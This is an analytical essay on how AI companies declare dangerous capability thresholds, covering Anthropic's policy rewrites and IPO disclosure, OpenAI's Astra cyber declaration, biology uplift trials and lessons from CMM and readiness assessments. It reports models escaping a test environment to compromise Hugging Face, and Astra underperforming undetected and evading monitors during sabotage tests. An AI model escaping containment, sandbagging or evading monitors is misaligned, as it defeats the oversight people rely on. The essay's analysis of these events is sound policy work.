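Declaring that a model had reached the next thresholds, CBRN-4 and AI R&D-5, would have burdened the company far more, because staff expected them to require protection against state-backed attackers. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve this in time without pausing development, potentially for years, or prioritizing security so heavily that the effect would be similar. Yet in early 2026 the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching those capabilities within two years.

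He describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that Anthropic's models lacked the relevant capabilities and that its safeguards were on track to be strong enough. This pressure favours both errors that the older record predicts. He does not think the company gave in by making unreasonable calls.

In the model, Anthropic was heading for the bottom row of the table, where a company would lose more by declaring than it could expect to lose by staying silent, even if it were certain of a crossing. Karnofsky also doubted that a declaration would help anyone else. He expected a long period in which the company could neither show that its models were safe nor convince outsiders that they were dangerous. He thought most people would see a pause during that period as crying wolf.

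He used the pressure as one of his main arguments for a new policy, but his testimony about it is fairly credible because it reflects badly on his employer. His assurance that the company made no unreasonable calls is weaker evidence. People under pressure to reach a conclusion are poor judges of whether the pressure affected them, and outsiders would need the test results and internal discussions to check his claim.

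### Anthropic drops the pause commitment

Version 3 of the policy, in February 2026, removed the implied commitment to pause. Anthropic says its main reason was a collective action problem. If it paused to add safeguards while others carried on without them, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and it would lose its ability to do safety research. The company acknowledges that this situation had not yet arisen. According to Semafor, an executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

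A second reason for the change was that the old policy, as GovAI explains, gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that it had reached a threshold, which could mislead the public about the risk. Karnofsky expected honest risk reports to be easier to write once the company's own conclusions no longer triggered excessive consequences. He wanted to make the change early because he thought dropping the commitment at the last possible moment would send other companies a much worse signal.

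GovAI's initial reaction was rather negative, mainly because it was concerned that Anthropic had become more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. Releasing a model without adequate safeguards while a pause commitment was in force would have brought public scrutiny and perhaps intervention by regulators. An actual pause would also have shown the world that Anthropic took the danger seriously. A risk report in which Anthropic admits to a high risk and then justifies the release would not have the same effect.

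GovAI also said that Anthropic had let people believe the commitment was binding, so some now trusted its promises less, and that other companies might use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. It objected that Anthropic would still largely set its own goals and judge its own progress, and that the company no longer promised to argue in writing that it had reduced risks to acceptable levels, as the old policy had required at AI R&D-4. GovAI thought Anthropic could have promised more without waiting for rivals, for example a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, or board approval before it released models above a certain capability.

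On balance, GovAI came to prefer the new policy. It had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and the commitment to do so had always been conditional. The second version of the policy had a clause letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. GovAI thought it was better to drop the commitment openly than to keep it and then use this clause, because that would have given Anthropic a reason to argue that its models added little risk, even when they added a lot.

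A lab may declare a dangerous level sooner if its policy requires a weaker response, but that response also prevents less harm. Suppose a lab builds ten models whose chances of having crossed a threshold are 5 percent, 15 percent and so on up to 95 percent, so that on average five have crossed it. Using the earlier numbers, a lab with a strict policy, for which declaring costs 100, declares the three most suspicious models, of which 2.55 on average have crossed the threshold. A lab with a softer policy, for which declaring costs 30, declares eight models, of which 4.8 on average have crossed it. If the strict response prevents 90 percent of the harm from each dangerous model, the strict policy does as much good as making 2.3 of the five harmless. The softer policy does better only if its response prevents more than about 48 percent of the harm from each. These numbers are also invented, but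 they show why GovAI could reasonably welcome more honesty and still worry about what Anthropic would do after an honest declaration.

Karnofsky did not believe that any leading AI company would unilaterally pause or significantly slow its development because of a policy like this. His prediction could soon be tested.

### OpenAI declares Astra Critical

Less than six months later, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks. It had disclosed in July 2026 that some of its models had escaped a test environment and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Then, on August 7, it announced that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Astra had not been involved in the Hugging Face incident.

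| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
| --- | --- |
| August 7 | It announced that it could not rule out Critical for Astra, and paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter security rules |
| August 18 | It kept its largest planned training run on hold and said that it would revise its Preparedness Framework |
| August 28 | It restarted a large training run that it had paused |
| September 1 | It confirmed that Astra was Critical and judged the safeguards sufficient for release |
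| September 3 | It began to release the model as GPT-6 Astra, with its most advanced cybersecurity functions restricted |

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says that the company reached its conclusion the night before the August 7 announcement, from tests run over the previous few days. OpenAI was still assessing the model and had rated no earlier model above High for cybersecurity. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had volunteered its plan to delay the release. Axios' *Exclusive: OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that no leading lab had previously committed to slowing one of its own models because of cyber risks.

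OpenAI continued the Astra training and tests that already met the new security rules, but paused a significant number of other jobs until it had moved them to more secure systems. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimates that monitoring added about 20 percent to the computing needed to run the models in the monitored work, but gives no figure in dollars. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) only that the release was late by "a certain number of weeks", first because everything had stopped after Hugging Face and then because the company took extra time over safety. Some of the delay would therefore have happened without the threshold.

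By September 1, OpenAI had stronger evidence. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known security flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen those flaws during training, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently, and Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led trials, it broke out of a well-protected web browser to run commands on the computer and gained full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user's account.

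The formal designation was a much smaller sacrifice for OpenAI than the August warning. The company confirmed that Astra was Critical four days after restarting the large training run and two days before the launch, in the same announcement that declared its safeguards good enough for release. The August 7 warning is a better test of the incentive model because OpenAI still had weeks of delay ahead of it and could have waited for clearer results.

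OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical, even though its framework still called for a halt to development at that level until the company had specified adequate safeguards. Evidently, a company may disclose a possible danger even when the consequences have not been softened. However, OpenAI did not say that Astra had reached the level, and it continued some of the work. Eleven days later, it announced that it would change the framework.

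OpenAI also limited Astra's advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers at launch and planned to expand access later. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI conceded the limits would block some legitimate work by agencies and businesses trying to fix their own systems. But the rest of the model went to a limited set of organisations first, and paying ChatGPT users and software developers were to have it "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

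### Why OpenAI may have spoken up

Real caution would explain why OpenAI acted overnight and paused internal work that outsiders could hardly see. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, called the pause a positive sign. She thought it could show other labs how to give themselves enough time to meet reasonable safety standards.

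Self-interest could have led to the same decision, because the Hugging Face incident had made silence riskier. Journalists and officials were already examining OpenAI's models, and a second incident involving a model the company privately suspected was Critical would have done it severe damage. In the earlier example, if the chance of exposure rose from 0.3 to 0.8, the threshold for declaring would fall from 0.67 to 0.25 for a lab facing a cost of 100. OpenAI had also already paused some training, so the announcement added less cost than it would have in June.

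Keeping its staff gave OpenAI another reason to pause. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that OpenAI was making a legitimate effort to avoid releasing misaligned models, and that more of its researchers would have left without a pause. The company had recently lost its head of safety systems, its head of ethics and others who had worked on safety. If Freedman is right, caution is hard to separate from self-interest, since a company can protect its business by keeping employees who care about safety.

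Publicity explains OpenAI's actions in August less well than those in September. OpenAI was trying to regain the initiative from Anthropic, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026), and its restricted launch resembled Anthropic's earlier release of its Mythos model. Calling Astra the first Critical model suggested to customers that it was exceptionally capable. But OpenAI could have made that claim at the launch without delaying it for weeks. Its August announcements also drew attention to a security failure.

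OpenAI did not obviously overstate its safeguards. Its *Safety overview* (2026), published on launch day, reports that Astra could deliberately underperform in tests without detection when researchers pushed it to evade the monitors. Astra could also sometimes get past those monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks it had been told to attempt. A company interested only in reassuring customers would probably have left this out. However, the release still depended on OpenAI's own judgement that the safeguards were good enough.

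Karnofsky's prediction was reasonably accurate. OpenAI did slow down on its own, but only for weeks, and it is debatable whether that counts as a significant amount. Anthropic maintained on August 14 that its models did not require a pause as long as it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. Axios noted that the companies seemed to have swapped roles, since Anthropic had traditionally been the more cautious in public. The companies were assessing different models under different policies, so the contrast doesn't show that either was wrong.

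### Anthropic meets its AI research threshold

Anthropic made its own declaration on November 10, telling investors that it had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. The statement appeared in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), part of the filing US companies must make before selling shares to the public for the first time. Anthropic was offering 825 million shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each, or roughly $60 billion in total.

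Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared the wording of three versions of the filing. On October 26, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its development until afterwards. On November 2, it added that this had happened before and that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10, it declared that it had met the threshold and removed a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

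Anthropic based the declaration on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress, not on a particular model. A day earlier, it had published its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, and concluded with some uncertainty that the model had not met the threshold. The two statements are compatible because, under the policy, the company also meets the threshold if it expects progress to double, with AI plausibly responsible for much of the increase.

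By then, declaring that a model had reached the threshold required much less of Anthropic. The old policy would have required ASL-4 security, which Karnofsky had thought out of reach without something like a pause. Version 3.4 lists protection against state-backed thieves among its recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" these alone. At the threshold, Anthropic itself plans to do ambitious security research, keep thorough records of its AI development, systematically check how its models behave and improve its internal tests of its safeguards. It must also report on this work to at least one outside reviewer.

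Some of this work was already complete. One aim of the plan was for Anthropic's own search for jailbreaks to outperform everyone in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company reached a version of this goal, limited to chemical and biological weapons, on October 6. The rest of the work may still be expensive, and Anthropic said it was evaluating the implications of meeting the threshold. But the plan did not oblige it to stop training or releasing models.

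The incentive model predicts this sequence. Karnofsky felt pressure not to make a declaration when it could have led to a pause. Nine months after Anthropic removed that consequence, it declared a threshold based on its expectations, without waiting for a model that met it. Karnofsky's hope that softer consequences would make honesty easier also seems more plausible than it did in February.

Anthropic's models had improved a great deal over the same nine months, though, so the company might have declared under the old policy too. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the line by July 15, although most of the researchers involved leaned against that conclusion. A single declaration is not enough to tell whether the policy change or the better models mattered more.

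Securities law may explain the timing more simply. A company can be liable to investors if its registration statement misleads them by leaving out important facts. Anthropic had already told investors that it had not designated any model as exceeding the threshold. If its view then changed, leaving that statement in place would have been risky, whatever burdens the declaration brought under its own policy. The repeated revisions and the lack of a separate announcement fit this explanation well. So does the rest of the prospectus, in which the company warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (2026).

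Securities law explains less about why Anthropic made the determination in the first place. It discourages misleading statements about a threshold, but the company still had to decide whether its expectations were strong enough to meet its own definition. A company determined to avoid the label could probably have kept saying that it might meet the threshold soon.

The declaration may also have appealed to investors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the October filing as a plan to have AI improve AI, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. He also thinks the company played down the danger. To an investor who accepts the plan, meeting the AI research threshold means the plan is working. A rating of dangerous capability could then attract funding, much as a high TRL does, and the older worry about inflated ratings would apply to it too.

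Anthropic does not seem to have been seeking publicity. It put the statement in a long legal document, gave no date or size for the acceleration it expected, and did not name the future models involved. It also had reason to avoid attention. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company warned in the same filing that its stance on safety could bring heavier scrutiny or disproportionate regulation. Perhaps it wanted to inform investors without making headlines, which would serve both its legal interests and its share price.

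Caution could also explain Anthropic's declaration. Its definition allows it to act on expectations because a company that waits for proof of faster progress may learn of it too late, and Anthropic had just admitted to missing an earlier acceleration. But a cautious declaration should lead to action, and the strongest evidence of caution would be restrictions or spending that the company had not already planned.

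### Evidence that could separate the explanations

Outsiders can't see the most important number, which is p, the probability that lab staff assign to a model having crossed the threshold. A lab could have its staff record p and the expected cost of a declaration before each decision, give the records to an outside body, and publish them a year or two later. If self-interest drives the decisions, the lab would wait for a higher p when a declaration costs more. If the lab is mainly cautious, it would declare at a low p whatever the cost. The records would also need to cover models that the lab decided not to declare, since the incentive model predicts that the errors will be failures to declare.

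Such records could also show how much securities law mattered to Anthropic. If staff had concluded in September that the company had met the threshold, but it told nobody until the filing, the share sale probably forced the disclosure. If they concluded this in November and the company published it within days, the law may have affected only where the company published it. Anthropic's later behaviour will also help show this, because investors care about AI that speeds up AI research but have less reason to welcome news that a model could help to develop a new biological weapon. If the company is prompt to declare the first kind of threshold and slow to declare the second, investors and their lawyers are probably the reason.

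If companies declare dangerous levels to get publicity, some declarations should be false alarms, with outside testers finding the model well below the threshold. Companies would also tend to declare levels at product launches and lift the restrictions soon afterwards without improving the safeguards. OpenAI's evidence for Astra makes a false alarm unlikely, but the other two signs are worth checking over the following months.

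The best evidence of real caution would be a company accepting a long delay to an unreleased model when no recent incident has drawn attention to it and no share sale is approaching. OpenAI's August 7 announcement comes closest, but it followed the Hugging Face incident, and OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public.

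## Can tests show that an AI model has crossed a level?

A company willing to declare that its model has reached a dangerous level still has to find out whether it has. If the company wants rivals and regulators to respond too, its evidence has to convince them.

For most TRLs, people can observe the evidence. To reach TRL 6, engineers build a high-fidelity prototype and operate it in a relevant environment. NASA's draft definitions, which the National Academies reprinted, also require documented test results that agree with the engineers' predictions. Assessors may disagree about which environments are relevant, but they can examine the same prototype and results.

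A capability threshold for weapons concerns what attackers could do with a model. In its October 2024 policy, Anthropic said it would compare what attackers could achieve with full access to the model and what they could achieve with the online resources of 2023. These hypothetical attackers have money and up to a year, but start without specialised expertise. Nobody can run this experiment, because it would mean helping volunteers to build weapons. Anthropic acknowledged in a footnote that the comparison is "hard to make in practice".

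### The zone of ambiguity

AI companies therefore start with substitutes, such as written questions and computer exercises about biology. As long as models scored low, these tests gave good evidence of low risk, because a model that couldn't answer a virologist's questions probably couldn't guide a novice through an experiment either. But in early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026).

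Anthropic says its models are in a "zone of ambiguity". They pass most of the biology tests that the company can run quickly and easily, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the results don't support a strong argument that the risk is high either. The tests are easier than the threshold, so a model that fails them is probably below it, while a model that passes could be on either side.

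Testing how well people do with a model's help doesn't settle whether the model has crossed a level if the test is only on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) recruited 10 people without scientific backgrounds and 47 with scientific backgrounds and programming experience, none of whom knew much biology. Novices with AI did up to about four times as well on computer-based biology tasks as novices without it, and they beat experts' scores on several of the tests. But someone who can pick the right answer with a model's help may still fail at laboratory work, for example by contaminating cell cultures.

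### The wet-lab trial

To learn more, Anthropic supported what it calls an extensive wet-lab trial, in which people handle real biological materials. Anthropic doesn't name the trial, but the description fits the one reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group where AI companies discuss safety, helped fund the reported trial, and Anthropic staff helped design and run it.

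In the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use both the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with no safety classifiers switched on. The participants received no laboratory training apart from safety rules. They had to find their own methods and choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Staff who didn't know which group a sample came from checked the results.

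Three core tasks together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence, although the participants made only a harmless virus. The table combines the trial's main result with the rates for each task in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial.

| Task | Succeeded with AI and internet | Succeeded with internet only |
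| --- | --- | --- |
| Measuring liquids accurately (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The bottom row, the main measure the researchers chose in advance, reflects four people who succeeded in the AI group and five in the other. The researchers had planned for far more successes, about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. With so few, the trial had about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling.

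After seeing how few people had succeeded, Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all five tasks. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent range of 0.74 to 2.62. AI could have reduced the chance of success by a quarter or more than doubled it. Some benefit is likely, because a larger share of the AI group completed 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. A very large benefit is unlikely, at least for these models and users.

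Even a precise estimate might not have shown whether the models had crossed Anthropic's threshold. The threshold requires "significant" help but gives no number, so people could agree that the effect was 1.4 and still disagree about whether that was "significant". The trial also differed from the situation the threshold describes. Its participants had a fully equipped laboratory, which a real attacker would need to set up, but they had eight weeks instead of a year. They also may not have used the models well. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded a picture, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped a model find the problem.

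The trial was still useful for reaching agreement. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of 12 percent without AI and 27 percent with it, so the result surprised many of them. Their estimates of biological risk moved noticeably closer together after they saw the result and one another's forecasts, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. They also gave an estimate that would be more useful to a regulator than the word "significant". If a repeat of the trial found that AI made novices five times as successful, they would associate that result with a doubling of the chance of a human-caused outbreak.

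### How newer models overtake a trial

The trial began on June 26, 2025. Participants received GPT-5 on August 7 and Claude Opus 4.1 on August 18, four days before the last session. Hong and colleagues published their results on February 18, 2026, and by then Anthropic had released Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Anyone assessing whether Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold had to rely on evidence about models from the previous summer.

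Because of this delay, a slow trial can show that current models are dangerous but not that they are safe. If the trial had shown that the models of mid-2025 helped novices a great deal, people could reasonably have assumed that later models would help at least as much. But a small or uncertain effect is little evidence of how much a better model would help.

The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year of dedicated work. One of its organisers, writing for METR, notes that companies typically have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. He proposes that companies continue to run quick tests on every model, with a trial like this one about twice a year to check what the quick tests mean. If a trial then finds a serious problem, a company can tighten the safeguards on a model that runs on its own computers. It can't do that once it has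 published the model's weights, so the proposal doesn't suit models that anyone can download.

### One threshold, five wordings

Anthropic has had trouble even deciding what a test should show for AI that automates AI research. It added a threshold for this capability in October 2024 and has reworded it four times.

| Policy version | What crosses the threshold |
| --- | --- |
| 2.0, October 2024 | AI can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, or one year brings as much progress as two average years between 2018 and 2024 |
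| 2.1, March 2025 | The same two conditions, now as separate thresholds called AI R&D-4 and AI R&D-5 |
| 3.0, February 2026 | A model could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| 3.1, April 2026 | AI could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress is twice as fast as it would be without significant help from AI |
| 3.4, July 2026 | As in April, but progress must also be twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period before AI helped significantly |

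Doubling the rate of progress squares the yearly improvement, because progress in AI multiplies. In the April version's example, each year developers use three times as much computing power and their algorithms become three times as efficient, which together make a 9-fold improvement. A company that doubles this rate makes two years of progress in one, so it achieves an improvement of 9 × 9, or 81-fold, rather than 18-fold.

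Anthropic adds that this differs from doubling researchers' productivity. Suppose AI doubles the rate at which algorithms improve, from 3-fold to 9-fold a year, but the company can't obtain chips any faster. The total improvement is then 3 × 9, or 27-fold. To reach 81-fold without obtaining chips faster, the company would have to make its algorithms 27 times as efficient in a year, three times their original rate of progress (3 × 3 × 3).

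The original threshold used a higher baseline. Anthropic estimated that AI had improved about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024, by multiplying 4.2 for computing power, 2.8 for algorithms and 3 for improvements made after the main training. Two years of progress in one year would therefore mean a roughly 1,000-fold improvement. But the last factor was an informal estimate. A factor of 2 would have put the threshold at about 550-fold, and a factor of 4 at about 2,200-fold.

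Anthropic has described several of the rewrites as clarifications, but most of them also changed the substance. In March 2025, it kept the two capabilities unchanged but relaxed the security it expected the lower one to require. The October 2024 version had said that a model with either capability would probably need protection against theft by states, especially if progress accelerated dramatically. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) required only ASL-3 security for the lower capability, AI R&D-4.

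Anthropic's February 2026 policy removed the AI R&D-4 threshold altogether. Two weeks earlier, the company had concluded that Opus 4.6 did not cross that threshold, but said that ruling it out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Anthropic may have removed the threshold partly because it could no longer test whether a model had crossed it. The new policy instead has a separate threshold for models that could sabotage important work, which covers much of the danger that AI R&D-4 was meant to address. But a model that could do a junior researcher's whole job no longer crosses a threshold for that reason alone.

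The April rewrite settled an ambiguity in the February wording, which readers had pointed out could refer to either AI progress or researchers' productivity. Anthropic said it had always meant progress. It told the public that the rewrite did not significantly affect the policy's substance, although the policy's changelog mentions "some substantive changes" to this threshold. One of those changes replaced the historical baseline of 2018 to 2024 with the pace at which AI would be progressing now without much help from AI, which nobody can observe.

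July's version clearly excluded a case that the April version seems to have included. Suppose progress would have slowed from 9-fold to 3-fold a year without AI's help, but AI kept it at 9-fold. Because 9 is 3 × 3, AI has doubled the rate compared with what it would have been. Under the July wording this doesn't count, since progress is no faster than before, and the company would have to reach 81-fold (9 × 9). Anthropic explains that it wants to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement, and that a steady rate might just continue. The reason is sensible, and the new comparison with past progress is easier to check, but it also makes the threshold harder to cross. In the same changelog, Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

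The evidence was also weak. For its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic relied on internal research tests, monitoring for signs of acceleration and a survey of how its staff used its models, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR (2026) judged that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion about this threshold. It thought the survey provided little evidence because the sample was small and people are bad at judging how much AI helps them.

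The threshold could still be met after these rewrites, since Anthropic declared in November 2026 that it had met it. But the rewrites make it a poor focal point, because a rival or regulator that had planned around the October 2024 wording would have been preparing for a different event.

### When success is easy to see

OpenAI's evidence that Astra had reached Critical for cybersecurity was much more direct. Testers can tell whether an attack worked by checking whether it gave them control of a computer. They don't need to recruit novices or estimate how those novices would have done without the model. Outsiders can also check some of the results, such as the two previously unknown flaws from OpenAI's internal test. OpenAI was reporting these to the software's maintainers, who can confirm that they are real.

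Cyber tests also become too easy, but they are quicker to replace than biology tests, where a replacement can require another year of laboratory work. Astra succeeded much more often than OpenAI's previous model on the test that the company built to follow ExploitBench, while producing far less text. The unknown flaws are even better evidence, because Astra could not have memorised them.

OpenAI still had to judge how far its test results generalise. One way for a model to reach Critical is to find and exploit unknown flaws in "many" well-protected critical systems, but the company describes expert-led tests on one browser and one operating system. A failed attack would also have been harder to interpret. One working attack proves that a model can carry it out, but a failure can also mean that the testers used the model badly or that the model held back. OpenAI found that Astra could hold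 back undetected when researchers pushed it to.

OpenAI resolved its doubts about Astra in 25 days, but Anthropic was still uncertain about its threshold for biological weapons nine months after activating ASL-3.

### Acting without proof

One reply is that a company doesn't need to know exactly when a model crosses a threshold, because it can treat doubtful cases as crossings. Anthropic did this under its October 2024 policy, which required it to check that such a model didn't also need the next set of safeguards. In the same policy, Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance, because they could miss new risks or be too cautious, and because its best tests changed frequently.

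The rule works well when safeguards are a small burden compared with the harm they might prevent. If a company would add safeguards at any probability above 5 percent that a model has crossed the level, it would make the same decision at 20 percent as at 60 percent. Anthropic activated ASL-3 for Opus 4 on roughly this basis. Waiting for the trial's results would have left the model without those protections for nine months.

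If the safeguards are so expensive that the company would add them only when the chance that the model has crossed the level is above 40 percent, it again needs tests good enough to tell a 20 percent chance from a 60 percent one. Staff applying the rule also still have to judge, from thin evidence, whether a model is far enough below a threshold, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.6 and AI R&D-4. Anthropic partly got around this problem by publishing a report on the risk of sabotage even though it had concluded that the model was below the threshold.

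The greater damage is to coordination. Anthropic found that its uncertainty made "a weak external case" for action across the industry. A rival might accept the 20 percent figure and still do nothing, because safeguards would cost it more or because it worries less about the harm. A legislator who wants to restrict an industry will probably need better evidence than a company's inability to rule out that its model has crossed a level.

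Outsiders also learn little about a model from a precautionary declaration. Under the rule, a model with a 6 percent chance of being dangerous would receive the same safeguards as one with a 95 percent chance. And once models pass all the quick tests, a company may be unable to show that any new model is below the threshold, so it would make the same declaration for every one.

### Which thresholds testers can check

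Testers can check a threshold well if the model does the whole task itself, the result is easy to see, and the task has a harmless version. Many cyber thresholds meet these conditions, and part of OpenAI's Critical threshold for biology might too. That part concerns a model that carries a threat through its whole production cycle without human help. Testers could ask the model to make something harmless by similar methods, although they would still have to judge how similar the two tasks were.

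Thresholds that depend on how much a model helps people are harder to test, because testers need many participants and a comparison group. Testers can still measure how much a model helps novices with established techniques, as in the wet-lab trial, if they run larger trials and repeat them often. Help for experts is even harder to measure because, according to the METR post, expert teams are difficult to recruit and success is difficult to define when the research is new. Anthropic's former CBRN-4 threshold, which concerned help for state weapons programmes, had both problems, and a realistic test could also produce dangerous knowledge.

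Whether tests can show that a model has sped up AI research depends largely on the baseline. One sign that a model has reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement is that AI progress is much faster than it was in 2024. People could disagree about what counts as a generation of progress, but they can compare dates. However, they would know that the threshold had been crossed only after months of very fast progress, which is probably too late for a threshold meant to give warning. Anthropic's threshold lets the company act earlier, based on what it expects, but outsiders then have to trust its forecast.

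## Do outside assessors keep ratings accurate?

A company's forecast is easier to rely on if someone independent has seen the data behind it. Buyers of software and weapons have used assessors for this purpose for decades, and in 2026 AI companies began to let assessors work inside their offices. An assessor's value probably depends on who pays, who chooses the assessor, what the assessor can see and who may publish the findings.

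### How consistent CMM ratings were

The Software Engineering Institute licensed the people who led CMM assessments, but the companies being rated hired them, and the institute did not certify the results. A customer comparing two suppliers therefore had to hope that different assessors applied much the same standard.

*The Internal Consistency of Key Process Areas in the Capability Maturity Model* (Jung and Goldenson, 2002), the institute's study of the ratings' reliability, analysed 676 assessments from January 2000 to April 2002. It measured whether the parts of a rating were consistent with each other, but didn't directly test whether two teams would agree about the same company.

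The CMM has 18 process areas, such as project planning, and assessors mark each one as satisfied or not. If the areas that belong to a level all reflect the same underlying maturity, a company that satisfies one of them should usually satisfy the others. Jung and Goldenson measured this with a statistic called Cronbach's alpha. For N areas whose ratings have an average correlation of r, it is:

α = N × r / (1 + (N − 1) × r)

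Alpha is 0 if the areas are unrelated and 1 if every company satisfies either all of them or none. With five areas, an average correlation of 0.3 gives an alpha of 0.68, and an average correlation of 0.64 gives about 0.9. Jung and Goldenson took 0.9 as the minimum for ratings that people use to make important decisions.

The process areas for level 2 formed one group, those for level 3 a second, and those for levels 4 and 5 a third. Alpha was above 0.9 in each group. These results support the model's design, but because levels 4 and 5 grouped together, they give less support to customers who insisted on level 5.

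Ratings can be too high even when alpha is high. Suppose that half of all companies satisfy all five areas and the other half satisfy none, so alpha is 1. If assessors wrongly pass half of the companies that satisfy none on every area, alpha is still 1, but a third of the companies that passed should have failed. Jung and Goldenson say they left out systematic error of this kind. They also used only assessments that companies had commissioned to improve their own work, which gave the companies less reason to cheat than if they had been competing for a contract.

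They cite an earlier survey about assessments under a related international standard, which ranked 24 factors that affect reliability. The two most important were the lead assessor's experience and competence, and the lead assessor's knowledge of the standard. So the result depended heavily on the lead assessor, whom the company picked.

Letting companies choose their assessors can raise ratings even if every assessor is honest. In an invented example, a company falls just short of a level, and each assessor has a 10 percent chance of passing it by mistake. If the company hires five assessors in turn and shows customers only the best result, its chance of getting the level is 41 percent (1 − 0.9⁵). Customers could not have detected a company doing this, because the institute kept its assessment records private.

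### The reforms of 2006 and 2007

After the rating scandals and the Pentagon's reviews, CMMI's sponsors changed the rules in version 1.2. The table shows the main changes that Defense AT&L described in 2007.

| Weakness | New rule |
| --- | --- |
| A rating lasted for life | It expires after three years |
| An employee could lead the assessment and award the level | The leader must come from outside the company |
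| Customers often couldn't tell which part of a firm had earned the level | A disclosure statement lists the projects and units, and the percentage of projects in the sample |
| A company could announce its level without a check | The institute must review and accept the result first |
| Defence contractors could choose whether to post their disclosure statements | They must post them for government buyers if they want the rating to count |
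| Assessors disagreed about what levels 4 and 5 required | The leader must check that the company applies advanced methods to processes that matter to its business |

The sponsors also required companies to use their standard processes from the start of each new project, because some had adopted them late or not at all. The institute began setting qualifications for people who assess levels 4 and 5.

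These rules deal well with old ratings and with companies that advertised one division's level as if it covered the whole firm. They do less about gaming, because a coached employee can give the same answers to an outside leader as to an inside one. The company still hired the leader, and the rest of the assessment team could be its own staff.

There is little evidence on whether ratings became more accurate. The 2007 article said that the integrity of assessments had "significantly improved", but it gave no figures from before and after the reforms and was written by officials who had helped to sponsor them. The new disclosure statement had been compulsory for less than a year.

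From 2006 onwards, the expiry rule required companies with old ratings to go through a new assessment under stricter rules or stop claiming a level. If the institute had published how many of them kept their level, customers could have estimated roughly how many of the old ratings were too high. The estimate would have been rough because some companies may really have got worse in the meantime, and those that expected to fail could have let their ratings lapse.

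### Assessors for weapons programmes and their suppliers

GAO's 2020 guide divides a technology readiness assessment into five steps. A programme plans the assessment and selects the team, identifies the critical technologies, assesses them, writes a report and uses the findings. GAO says a good assessment is credible, objective, reliable and useful.

A project can raise its overall TRL by treating an immature part as standard engineering that needs no rating. Independent team members can object to this because the team is in place before anyone identifies the critical technologies. A team that answers to the project's manager is less likely to object.

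The guide also allows for self-assessments, which managers and developers carry out for their own use. Some experts the GAO consulted worried that the full procedure would cost too much to repeat often, and that managers would stop assessing their technologies at all. The GAO therefore lets managers adapt the procedure for self-assessments. This seems sensible, because managers have little reason to exaggerate when they want to know what to fix next, unlike when they want permission to start building a weapon.

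Agencies do not have to follow the guide, but the GAO may use it to judge their programmes. The GAO works for Congress, so the programmes it audits do not hire or pay it. Companies that sold CMM assessments were hired or paid by the organisations they assessed.

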